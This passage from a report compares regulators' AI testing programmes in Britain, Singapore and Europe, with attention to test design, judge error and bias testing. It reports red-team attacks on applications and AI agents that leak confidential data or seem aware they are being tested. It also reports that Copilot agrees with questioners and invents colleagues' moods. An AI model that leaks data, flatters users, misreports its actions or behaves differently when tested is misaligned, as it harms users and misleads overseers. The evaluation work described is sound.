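The terms of reference set no minimum number of customers, no maximum error rate and no level of human review. One bank might have an adviser approve every plan before the customer sees it, while another might check a few plans afterwards. Both fit the programme's name, but they are very different degrees of live testing.

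Each group's live testing lasts about six months, which is long enough for some products, such as fraud alerts, which an investigator can often confirm or reject within days. But if our bank signs up customers at a steady rate for six months, only half of them will have had a plan for three months or more when the test ends. The bank would know the three-month failure rate for only that half, and it would not know how any two-year plan turns out. Investment and pension products take longer still. The FCA lets a test run until there is enough monitoring data, but it also told firms to finish in time for the evaluation report.

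The FCA calls the programme exploratory and says it is neither an audit nor a technical certification. A firm that completes all three phases doesn't receive a certificate.

### The two groups

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Companies | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
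| Known uses | Debt resolution, financial advice, customer engagement | Targeted support for investments, credit score insights, agentic payments, detection of money laundering, customer identity checks |

Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists the first group's uses, and the FCA (2026) announced the second group's uses in April. Scottish Widows, a pensions company owned by Lloyds, appears in both groups, although the FCA described all eight members of the second as new.

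The risks differ considerably among the second group's uses. A bank can have an analyst review every money-laundering alert before it freezes an account. A comment on someone's credit score will probably go straight to the customer, who may apply for a loan because of it. In agentic payments, an AI agent makes payments on a customer's behalf, so a mistake can move money before anyone notices. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out separate expectations for such products. The April announcement does not identify which companies are testing which uses or describe how much human review each use has.

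### Automated advice in the first sandbox

The FCA's longest experience of live testing is with financial advice. Several firms tried automated advice on customers in the sandbox the FCA opened in 2016. As an extra safeguard, qualified financial advisers checked the advice the algorithms produced, according to the FCA's October 2017 report on the lessons from the sandbox.

Advisers checked the algorithm's advice before it was used, much like the doctors' checks in Utah, so good outcomes were partly due to the advisers. To learn whether the algorithm would work without them, a firm would need to record how often advisers changed its advice and how serious its mistakes were.

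Human checks also revealed more about the automated advice of that period, which typically came from a questionnaire and fixed rules. If an adviser noticed that the software recommended shares to people who needed their savings within a year, the firm could correct the rule for every future customer. A language model may give good advice to one such customer and bad advice to the next because the two phrased their questions differently. An adviser who has checked 100 of its answers therefore knows less about the next one than if the answers had come from fixed rules.

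### What companies expected to go wrong

The 67 responses to the 2025 consultation are still the most detailed public account of the problems, though they are opinions given before the tests began. Many firms told the FCA that their AI prototypes worked but never reached customers because of regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills. Towers calls this "POC paralysis" (POC means proof of concept) and wants the programme to end it. But some prototypes should not be launched, so the number that launch would be a poor measure of the programme's success.

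Respondents did not know how accurate an AI system should be before launch, and asked whether 90% was enough or whether they needed 95%. For 10,000 customers, 90% accuracy would mean 1,000 mistakes instead of 500, and the right threshold depends on what the mistakes are. Technical teams often compare the AI with the people who do the job now, but respondents were unsure whether it should match them or do much better. One firm said that colleagues expect AI to be nearly perfect even when no human could be.

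A few respondents pointed out that firms test models one at a time and then chain them together. If three chained models are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, the chain is right only about 86% of the time, a drop that separate tests of the models would not show.

Another worry was that a bank buying a model may be unable to find out the model's known biases or margins of error, because the supplier can't or won't provide them. Some firms therefore use only models they have built themselves. Respondents asked the FCA to explore a firm's responsibilities when a supplier refuses to provide this information.

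Some respondents wanted firms to track "outcome drift", meaning changes in who the AI accepts, refuses or flags. This would catch problems that an overall score doesn't show. For example, a lender's model could stay 95% accurate all year while refusing more and more creditworthy people over 60.

A few respondents were also concerned about personal liability. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior people at financial firms can be held to account if they fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area. These respondents said that nobody knows what reasonable steps are for AI, so managers who fear for their own careers hold back the more advanced systems.

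A small number of firms asked for a safe harbour that would give firms some regulatory comfort when they share their findings, including failures. Respondents also wanted the programme kept separate from the FCA's supervision of firms. The revised terms of reference provide for neither. They protect confidential information from outsiders, but participants, like Hong Kong's banks, would still report failures to their own supervisor. That gives them a reason to choose safe products for the test and to understate problems. The FCA could reduce this effect by asking every participant for the same monitoring data.

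### What the FCA has published since

The FCA published its Innovation Insights report alongside the announcement of the second group. The report's main figure is a 49% one-year rise in applications to the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, two of the FCA's other services for firms with new products. The rise shows growing demand for help, but the figure excludes AI Live Testing and doesn't measure whether any firm's AI worked.

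The FCA published its promised report on good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that it publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year. According to LawFuel, the report covers three areas: governance and accountability, operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running), and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work for good outcomes for their customers, including vulnerable ones. The report also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*), so the respondents' worry about suppliers remains.

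The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) combines examples from AI Live Testing with others from the Supercharged Sandbox, ordinary supervision and meetings with the industry, so it should not be read as early results from the live tests. The FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. AI Live Testing had only 14 participants, so the FCA must have found the failings at more than nine in ten of those companies in some other way.

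Lawyers have drawn different conclusions from the October report. Those quoted by Law360 expect tougher supervision and enforcement, and LawFuel advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. If Rundle is right, senior managers know little more about what counts as reasonable steps than when they asked in 2025.

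In a speech accompanying the report, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the FCA was putting into practice the recommendations of the Mills Review, which it had set up in January to study what advanced AI will mean for consumers, retail financial markets and regulators. She also said the FCA was becoming an "agentic regulator".

The FCA has delayed its evaluation more than once. It first promised the evaluation after about twelve months, then towards the end of 2026, and now in early 2027, after the second group finishes testing in December. The FCA plans to assess whether the programme met its objectives, and may then make it permanent. An assessment like that could resemble the Airlock's evaluations, which did not check the companies' results. A more useful report would list, for each system, which faults the firm knew about before launch, which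 it discovered with real customers, and how many customers it took to find them.

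## Singapore: outside testers on applications in use

In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations that had built or adopted generative AI applications with 16 companies that specialise in testing them. Sixteen of the 17 applications already had users, so they were closer to the public than most products in Britain's Airlock or Hong Kong's sandbox. But the tests were no more live than those in Britain or Hong Kong, because the testers used old records and invented inputs. The companies kept the scores private, so the pilot is mainly useful as an account of how to test an AI application. The most detailed failure rates from Singapore come from a 2026 experiment on AI agents in simulated workplaces.

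### Who took part and who saw the results

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking, health care and technology. Nine were in full production, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders, such as passengers at Changi Airport. A human was part of the workflow in 12 of the 17.

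IMDA brought the companies together and studied how each pair chose which risks to test for, designed the tests and ran them. It did not license the applications or require them to pass the tests, and it "sought no access" to the results.

A company therefore had less to lose from a bad score than Hong Kong's banks, whose own supervisor ran their sandbox. But the organisers' lessons rest on what volunteers told them about the process, and neither IMDA nor the public learned how often most of the applications failed.

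### Colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and laboratory findings on any tissue removed. An LLM extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps (growths in the bowel), and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should have the next examination. If it gets a fact wrong, a patient could come back years too late. The hospital hoped eventually to use the application without a human checking every summary.

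It had been scoring the summaries with an off-the-shelf quality measure and wanted to know whether the score was reliable. Such a measure may weight every statement equally, although a wrong polyp count can make an otherwise perfect summary useless.

The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the tester, SoftServe, replaced the single score with several checks. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised old reports for which its experts had recorded the correct facts and recommendation. A script compared the model's facts and recommendation with the experts'. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as fixed rules in code to check whether the recommendation followed from the facts. Another check looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) in a report that listed none.

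The scores are confidential, but SoftServe disclosed that the recommendation was sometimes right when the facts behind it were wrong. Suppose the guidelines call for an early return visit if a polyp is large or looks worrying under the microscope. One patient's polyp is both, and the model misreads its size. The recommendation is still correct, so testing only the final output would miss the error. The next patient's polyp is large but doesn't look worrying, and the same misreading leads the model to recommend a return visit that is too late. Checking the facts would have caught the error in the first patient's case.

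SoftServe also reported that extracting facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting them all at once. This conclusion is doubtful because the one-at-a-time method appears to have produced the machine-readable answer key, which would have guaranteed it the higher score. SoftServe found that its coded guidelines lacked some unusual cases, and it considered 100 reports too few to cover the variety of real ones.

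Advai, the company that now helps the FCA, attacked a fact-checking service called Checkmate that passes each query through several steps. Knowing each step's output helped Advai refine its attacks. The pilot's advice to inspect intermediate steps rests mainly on this case and one other.

### Client emails and money-laundering alerts

Standard Chartered's tool drafts investment emails for its relationship managers, who review them before clients see them. A draft might invent a figure or promise a return, which the bank's rules forbid. PwC, the tester, turned the bank's standing instructions to the model into a checklist, and a second LLM judged whether each draft met each requirement. The second LLM also compared drafts with the customer data to find contradictions and hallucinations.

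The bank began with 20 invented customers and two drafts for each, then worked with PwC to invent more customers, including unusual ones. The AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) explains that human experts graded some of the drafts to check the judge. The work took about 620 hours of staff time and only a few hundred dollars' worth of model use. The findings are confidential.

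PwC's method is a sensible way to test whether the tool follows the bank's instructions, but it can't show whether those instructions are complete. If the bank forgot to prohibit a certain kind of claim, the tool could make it and no item on the checklist would catch it.

The other financial case was FinMate, an assistant from the software company Tookitaki that summarises money-laundering alerts for investigators. The tester, Resaro, created artificial alerts so it knew the correct answers. It used an LLM to extract the amounts, dates and names from each summary and compared them with the original alerts. Resaro measured *precision*, the share of stated facts that are right, and *recall*, the share of required facts that the summary includes.

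This is a better test than the text-similarity scores that one Hong Kong bank used, because a wrong amount fails a direct check. But it depends on the LLM extracting the facts correctly.

Resaro tested 400 summaries, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025). Half were ordinary English cases, 100 were in Mandarin, and 100 had deliberately damaged inputs, such as negative ages. Resaro also asked FinMate's chatbot 300 questions, including some for forbidden information, such as another customer's personal details. Tookitaki had no client data to offer, so all the test data was synthetic. The companies published no scores, but Resaro advised giving such a system explicit instructions for odd data, which suggests that FinMate handled some of the damaged records badly.

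### Choosing the test and finding the data

The participants' accounts support the organisers' claim that it is hard to decide what to test. Even a standard measure such as "faithfulness" can be ambiguous. It can mean that the source supports a statement or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If an email says that a fund won an award and the bank's data don't include one, the email fails on the first meaning and passes on the second.

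The right answer can also depend on where the users live. Fourtitude makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, and its tester, AIDX, had to check it for content that would offend religious or racial sensitivities there. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes a grey zone of answers whose acceptability depended on local norms and legal precedents. Without comparable figures for other systems, AIDX also found it hard to interpret the share of attacks that succeeded.

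The evidence that test data are scarce is stronger, because participants in 13 of the 17 cases named scarcity as a challenge. Testers could not use live production data during the pilot, and few of the companies had suitable historical records. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands.

Testers who run only a few hundred cases will usually miss rare faults. In a guest article in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI wrote that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a fault that occurs in 0.01% of answers with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the fault.

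### How a judge's errors distort the failure rate

An LLM judged outputs in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the main report's table and text disagree). The AI Verify Foundation recommends calibrating such judges against humans, but it gives no error rates for those in the pilot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why these rates matter.

Suppose a bank's tool writes 1,000 emails and 40 of them contain a forbidden promise, so the true failure rate is 4%. The judge catches 70% of the bad emails and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, the error rates in Lee and colleagues' illustration. It flags 28 bad emails and 96 good ones, 124 in total, so the measured failure rate is 12.4%, about three times the true rate.

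The same judge can also make a poor tool look better than it is. If 400 of the emails were bad, it would flag 280 of them and 60 good ones, for a measured rate of 34% instead of 40%. The general relationship is:

measured rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

A tester who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate the true rate from the measured one. In the first example, the true rate is (0.124 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.04, or 4%.

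To estimate those error rates, humans must grade some of the same emails as the judge, and they must grade many emails when failures are rare. If they grade 100 good emails, their estimate of the false-alarm rate could easily be off by two percentage points. A false-alarm estimate of 8% would put the corrected failure rate of the bank's tool at 7.1%, or one in 14 emails, while an estimate of 12% would put it at 0.7%, or one in 145.

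The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller. If the bank cut the number of bad emails from 40 to 20, the measured rate would fall only from 12.4% to 11.2%. Comparing two models is even riskier, because a judge may make more mistakes on one than on the other. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), testers need to justify using a single calibration for several models, and when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

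These error rates are plausible, since radiologists often disagreed with the judge that Philips tested in Britain's Airlock. PwC's comparison with human experts was the right kind of check, but outsiders can't correct PwC's results without knowing the level of agreement.

### The permanent sandbox

IMDA made the programme permanent on 7 July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It added AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection to the scope, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025).

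The rules still limit regulators' role. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), regulators see test results only if a participant asks to share them. Regulators may observe, but a company can decline their involvement. Those that take part are not expected to assure the company that its product complies with the law.

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total presumably includes the pilot's 17, since the foundation listed 13 new cases. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and dosing.

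The company being tested pays any fees, and testers may use the sandbox to win business, so they have some reason to avoid upsetting a client. In May 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation programme for AI testers. It may help exclude incompetent testers, but the conflict of interest will remain if companies still choose their own.

One of the new cases involved an AI agent that interviews job applicants by chat, with no human in the loop. Its maker, impress.ai, had Asenion test it for problems such as data leaks. A separate test used invented CVs to look for bias in the company's scoring tools. Each question the agent asks depends on the whole conversation so far, which made it hard to restart an interview and repeat a test under the same conditions. According to the AI Verify Foundation, an LLM evaluated the agent's answers, and humans overrode the evaluations they thought were wrong.

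For each type of risk, Asenion stopped testing as soon as one attack succeeded. This is efficient if a single success is unacceptable, but it gives a poor estimate of how often attacks work. An attack that succeeds on the fifth attempt might work one time in five or one time in 50. The companies did not publish which attacks succeeded.

### Agents that do the job and leak the data

Singapore has also tested agents outside this sandbox. Google and three government agencies spent about four months from August 2025 trying out agents that operate a computer. In one trial, an agent checked government websites and found faults that the organisers had planted, such as inactive pages. In another, agents tested chatbots for safety. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that this work contained some errors but does not give an error rate.

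Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) published far more in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Researchers at the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes gave three unnamed models 12 routine office and personal tasks, and nobody tried to trick the agents. An LLM simulated the user, and most of the tools were local copies with invented data.

In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting included a reminder for colleagues to decide whether to sue the company. A safe agent would send the reminder only to colleagues. The judge examined the text and recipients of each email, because an agent can report that it sent the summary without mentioning that it attached the notes.

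If an agent never sent the email, the researchers marked the question of whether the email leaked anything as "not applicable" so that an incompetent agent would not appear safe.

The agents usually met 80% or more of the individual safety requirements, but far fewer runs were completely correct and safe, partly because one missed requirement fails the whole run. Some failures were systematic, though. When a pushy customer asked about a late delivery in Singapore's version of the test, two of the models always handled the order correctly but also broke at least one data rule in every run.

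Each institute built its own test environment and ran all 12 tasks ten times with each model. The table shows the share of runs that met every requirement, excluding 17 runs that hit a length limit.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, tested in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, tested in Korea | Korea's tasks, tested in Singapore | Korea's tasks, tested in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
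| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most of the results were similar in the two environments, but on Singapore's tasks model B completed 35 of 60 runs perfectly in one environment and only 21 of 60 in the other. The institutes had agreed on the tasks, the scoring criteria and the judge, whereas commercial testers usually choose their own methods, so their scores for the same product could differ even more. Baek and colleagues also found that some agents behaved as though they knew they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what they would do with a real company's files.

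## Data-protection and AI Act sandboxes in Europe

European data-protection authorities have mostly used their sandboxes to settle, before any test, whether the law allows an organisation to run its AI system at all. The results from Norway, Britain and France are therefore largely legal advice on systems still in development. One Norwegian university went much further in spring 2024, when it gave Microsoft's AI assistant to up to 15 users and let the assistant access their real email and files. The university concluded that it was not ready to give the assistant to everyone.

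*Reports from the sandbox projects*, published by Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, lists 17 projects, from a public-transport app to software that might search the open internet for the sexual exploitation of children. Participants get advice, which they are free to ignore, but no approval. The four newest reports, from February 2026, came from a sandbox that Datatilsynet shared with the financial supervisor. One covers how far banks may share data to fight money laundering, and concludes that current rules allow some sharing, but not much.

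Spain's pilot for the EU's AI Act also concentrates on compliance. A royal decree of November 2023 set it up so that companies could practise meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems before they had to. Spain admitted 12 systems in 2025, and in December of that year its AI supervision agency published 16 guides that draw on the pilot. They explain how to manage risks, keep logs, report incidents and meet other duties. Because they are manuals, they contain little information about how often the 12 systems failed.

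### A model that an agency may use but perhaps not build

NAV, Norway's welfare agency, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need follow-up two months later. Its advisers would use the prediction to decide whom to call to a meeting. NAV suspected that many of these meetings were unnecessary and wasted the time of employers, doctors, advisers and the people on leave. The sandbox project ran from spring to autumn 2021, according to NAV.

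Datatilsynet's *NAV* concludes that NAV had a legal basis for using the model to support advisers' decisions. But it was uncertain whether NAV could use personal information to develop the model.

When an adviser runs the model on a man with a back injury, NAV uses his data to decide on his own follow-up, which is why it holds the data. Training the model, however, requires the records of many people whose sick leave ended long ago and who gain nothing from the prediction. Datatilsynet noted that the laws under which public bodies handle personal information are seldom worded to allow machine learning. It advised that NAV would need a clear basis in legislation to develop the model further.

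The obstacle was legal and could be found without a live test, which would have revealed it too late, after NAV had already used everyone's records for training. However, the project did not set out to test NAV's suspicion about unnecessary meetings. A shadow run could have tested it, if NAV had later compared the predictions with how long people stayed on leave.

Choosing the data for a test can itself raise legal questions. Denmark's data-protection authority, also called Datatilsynet, covered both the reuse of data and the selection of test cases in *Dokumentassistent som støtteværktøj i forsikringssager*, its report on an insurer's document assistant.

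The metropolitan authority in Nantes, France, raised a similar question about a less intrusive use of AI. It wanted to show households on their water bills how their consumption compared with that of a similar household, which required data from water contracts and other parts of government. *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »* (2025), a set of recommendations from CNIL, the French data-protection authority, explains that CNIL and Nantes first considered the metropolitan authority's public-interest mission as the legal basis, since the processing would help residents save water and notice leaks. Lawyers could again answer the legal question before any household received a bill.

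### Looking for bias without the data that would reveal it

Several sandboxes had the same difficulty testing for discrimination. Checking whether a system works worse for an ethnic minority requires knowing who belongs to that minority, and data-protection law restricts the use of that information.

Akershus University Hospital, near Oslo, was developing a tool to predict heart failure. Datatilsynet, Norway's data-protection authority, and the country's anti-discrimination ombud worked with the hospital on whether the tool would be unjust if it diagnosed some types of patient better than others. In *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, Ranjbar, Skolt and colleagues (2023) describe the evaluation of the hospital's model, which classifies ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They point out that technical definitions of fairness often need measurable inputs and outcomes, while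 the regulations use general terms. They add that data on protected characteristics are generally unavailable, and that using them may conflict with other rules. If the records don't include ethnicity, the hospital can't directly check whether the model misses more heart failure in one ethnic group than in another.

A live trial would not have solved this, because the new patients' records would lack the same information. NAV had a partial solution. Datatilsynet distinguished between checking for discrimination with information already in the model and adding new information for the check. The second approach processes more personal data, so privacy and fairness conflict.

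British and French authorities handled this conflict differently. The British case concerned Onfido, which checks people's identities remotely. When someone opens a bank account online, they send a selfie and a photo of an identity document, and Onfido's software estimates whether the faces match. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) chose Onfido's project as one of ten from 64 applicants, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric travel and reducing algorithmic bias among projects chosen for UK ICO*.

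Onfido labelled its images by the country that issued the document. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), these labels probably reveal racial or ethnic origin, which the law specially protects. The ICO advised that Onfido could probably still use them, because British law has an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment. The exception does not apply if the company uses the data to make decisions about individuals, if the processing is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, or if the person has objected.

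CNIL took a stricter view in a project with France's employment agency. It held that the ban on processing sensitive data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even when the purpose is to audit an AI system. The agency would have to look for bias using data that are not sensitive but could lead to discrimination. CNIL thought Article 10 of the AI Act might lift this ban in certain well-defined cases.

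Both authorities were applying the GDPR, which lets national laws add exceptions for important public interests, and the ICO relied on an exception in UK law. A company in London could therefore run a bias test that an agency in Paris could not, because of a difference in national law rather than anything about the AI.

### What Onfido measured

The ICO published no error rates, but Onfido's researchers did, in a paper written during the sandbox project. *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition* (Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues, 2020) describes training the software on 6.8 million pairs of images, each made up of a selfie and a document photo.

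The software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates the distance between the two lists. If the distance is below a threshold, it accepts the pair as the same person. It can make two kinds of mistake. With *M* genuine pairs of images from different people, the error rates are:

false rejection rate = genuine pairs refused / *M*

false acceptance rate = mismatched pairs accepted / *M*(*M* − 1)

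The second formula divides by *M*(*M* − 1) because the researchers can compare each selfie with everyone else's document. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Bruveris and colleagues started with a model that scored 99.77% on a widely used public benchmark. When they set the threshold to accept one mismatched pair in 100,000, the model wrongly refused more than 20% of genuine pairs in Onfido's images. Further training on those images cut this to less than 1%.

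However, the same training significantly increased the gaps between countries. About 61% of the training pairs came from European documents and only 0.5% from African ones (the region was unknown for 18%). The researchers therefore tried showing the model more examples from smaller or poorly served groups. In one version, they regularly measured each group's false acceptance rate and gave more weight to the groups with the highest rates. A group with ten times the error rate of another got four times the weight. Balancing the training reduced the gaps, though the balanced model they compared with the others rejected slightly more genuine pairs overall.

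The first round of training lowered the overall error rate but also increased bias, so a company that watched only the error rate would have considered that round a complete success.

The size of the improvement is uncertain for two reasons. First, the labels record which country issued a person's document, not what the person looks like. A French citizen with Senegalese parents counts as French, so the test could miss differences between people with the same passport. ICO staff noted that Onfido planned to use finer categories later. Second, the test set had only 1,000 pairs from each country, which can be recombined into 999,000 mismatched pairs. A rate of one false acceptance in 100,000 would produce about ten per country, and chance could easily change that number by a third.

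These faults were in the model and its training data. Finding them required real images, since the public benchmark suggested that the model was nearly perfect. Onfido had already collected those images through its normal service, so a live test wasn't needed. But stored images can't show what happens to people after they are wrongly refused. The ICO thought a client would probably give a failed check a lot of weight and turn the person away, although it said clients should first take further steps, such as asking for more information. Only the banks' records of real applicants could show whether they take those steps.

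The ICO concluded that Onfido had "reportedly" reduced the bias significantly, a fair description because the evidence came from the company. The ICO's own findings were legal, and the most useful one for other AI suppliers concerned responsibility. Onfido processes data on a bank's behalf when it checks an identity for the bank, but it becomes legally responsible itself when it trains its models on images from many clients, because it decides how to use them.

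### When an adviser's choice counts as a human decision

France's employment agency, France Travail, brought CNIL a tool that suggests training courses for job seekers. An adviser types a request, and the tool combines it with the job seeker's profile and a catalogue of more than 20,000 courses. An LLM then recommends some of them. CNIL advised the agency from January to June 2024.

The main question was whether this amounted to an automated decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. CNIL went through the conditions one at a time:

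- The tool's suggestion could count as a decision, because it influences which courses the adviser offers. CNIL relied here on a 2023 judgment of the EU's highest court about credit scores.
- The decision would not be fully automated if the adviser's involvement was meaningful. The adviser must understand the tool well enough to spot errors, and have the time and freedom to reject its suggestions.
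- The effects did not seem significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Every job seeker is offered some training, and the tool doesn't control access to jobs.

CNIL concluded that Article 22 did not prohibit the tool. The third point alone was enough for that conclusion and requires no testing, but the second depends on how advisers behave. CNIL wrote that the tool could count as fully automated if an analysis showed that advisers, for example, always passed on its first suggestion. It was reassured by France Travail's plans for training, support and "AI correspondents" in the agency, but these are only reasons to expect that advisers will use their own judgement.

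Finding out would require observing real use, and simply counting how often advisers chose the first suggestion would not be enough. If they did so in 900 of 1,000 cases, that could mean either that the tool was good or that they were checking carelessly, as with the X-ray readers in Glasgow. France Travail could test this by swapping the first two suggestions in a random half of cases, provided both were suitable. If advisers still chose whatever appeared first 90% of the time, they would not be exercising much judgment. The same test would help with any system that gives a reviewer a ranked list, including some in health care.

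CNIL also worried that advisers might type details about a person's health or family into a free-text box. It suggested request templates, a list of blocked words, and alerts that appear when an adviser enters personal information. At a minimum, it wanted a notice in the tool and some training. Templates would offer the best protection, but they would remove much of the flexibility that makes an LLM useful. Storing the requests would help France Travail audit the tool for bias, but it would also create a new collection of personal data. The workshop identified the risk well, but measuring how often advisers reveal such details would require examining their actual requests.

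CNIL also found that the agency's course data came from several databases with different formats. It recommended a common format so that the tool wouldn't overlook some courses. The agency could fix this before launch.

The two teams also reviewed the job seekers' data for possible sources of bias, such as location or a gender inferred from a name, and found no particular risk of discrimination in the planned use. This review of the tool's input data is weaker evidence than a comparison of the courses recommended to a man and a woman with otherwise identical profiles.

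CNIL selected four AI projects for this round, but its recommendations cover only three. The third came from the Paris transport operator RATP, which was studying sensors that measure distance instead of recording ordinary video. In CNIL's view, whether the resulting data are anonymous depends on how the operator uses the technology.

### Copilot in a university's real files

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which has about 9,000 staff and 43,000 students, ran a trial to find out whether it could adopt Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial.

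Copilot differs from an ordinary chatbot because it applies retrieval-augmented generation to the organisation's own information, much as AutoMedica's tool did to medical guidelines. If an employee asks for a summary of the plans for a new laboratory, Copilot first searches the employee's emails, chats, calendar and files, and every shared document the employee has permission to open. It searches by meaning as well as by keyword. Copilot does not separate approved documents from drafts, so the summary may include a budget that the university rejected months ago.

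The trial began with five administrators from the IT department. The university's data-protection officer told them to remove files that Copilot shouldn't see, check what their accounts could reach, and warn colleagues before using Copilot on their data. The testers replied that they couldn't go through their tens of thousands of old emails and chats. The project leader accepted this because none of the five handled personnel matters or especially sensitive personal data.

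During this first phase, the administrators investigated cases of oversharing, in which more people can open a file than should be able to. They closed several areas to Copilot. They considered it "secure enough" for practical tests only after these steps, and the number of users then rose to ten and later to 15.

Datatilsynet's exit report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), describes how NTNU tried Copilot for drafting a policy report, summarising a meeting and handling cases by email. Datatilsynet had asked for real tasks that could be made public. On the six-degree scale, this was live use with prior review, because the accounts and the work were real and the testers remained responsible for checking what Copilot wrote.

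### Files that were open all along

The oversharing was a fault in the organisation's data that existed before Copilot. Copilot made it more dangerous by making the files easier to find. People repeatedly told Skipenes and colleagues that Copilot created no new risk, since it could only use what the employee could already open. They replied that searching years of messages by hand could take many hours, while Copilot takes seconds.

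Datatilsynet illustrated the difference with an incident without Copilot at another university. In June 2024 the newspaper *Khrono* reported that all employees of the University of Oslo could open job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments of them. The university argued that the risk of harm was lower because staff would have had to search for the files or come across them by accident. Datatilsynet said that such an argument usually has some merit, but much less if employees have Copilot. An employee who asks an innocent question about a colleague's background might get an answer taken from that colleague's job application.

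Datatilsynet added that files stored where the wrong people can open them are a very common problem. An administrator can find many of them without AI by listing who has access to each folder. Live use was therefore not strictly necessary, though it gave NTNU a good reason to look for such files.

It also would not have been enough. If NTNU had left one sensitive folder open to 300 of its 9,000 staff, 15 testers chosen at random would have included at least one of those 300 only about 40% of the time. NTNU did not choose its testers at random, and they seem to have come mainly from the IT department. Leaving out people who work on personnel matters made the trial safer, but it also left out the accounts with some of the most sensitive files.

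### What else the trial showed

Some of the other findings depended on real use much more than others. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether a simpler test could have found the same thing.

| Finding | What it concerned | Was real use needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot worked best for people who already knew the task and could spot its mistakes | Model and users | Yes, with staff doing their own work |
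| Checking its work sometimes took longer than doing the whole task by hand | Model and users | Yes |
| It could condense large files in minutes, a job that might take a person days | Model | No, old files would do |
| It gave references that users could not rely on | Model | No |
| It would assess a named colleague's mood from messages, and tended to agree with the questioner | Model and product design | No, invented messages would do |
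| Its functions could change from one day to the next | Product | Yes, or at least a long test |
| Staff might avoid meetings that Copilot records, or behave differently in them | Organisation | Yes, but the trial could not measure it |

The finding about moods was probably the most disturbing for employees. If a manager asks whether someone seems bad-tempered today, Copilot tends to answer yes, and it may make up feelings when it has little evidence. The employee cannot find out that the manager asked. Skipenes and colleagues assumed that "if it is possible to do, it will be done", and thought it unrealistic to rely on instructions to more than 70,000 users. They recommended switching off Copilot's access to places that staff regard as private or informal, such as email and chat. But Datatilsynet found that the product lacked such detailed controls, including a way to switch off access to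 users' mailboxes.

NTNU published no error rates. Copilot's Norwegian language support arrived when the practical phase was almost over, so the team could not run its tests as planned. The team also decided against a separate report on results because the product was changing so fast that the results might already be out of date. That is understandable, but it leaves other organisations with only the team's impressions. A count of wrong answers in each of the three kinds of work, with the date of the test, would have been useful even if it soon became outdated.

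### What the regulator added

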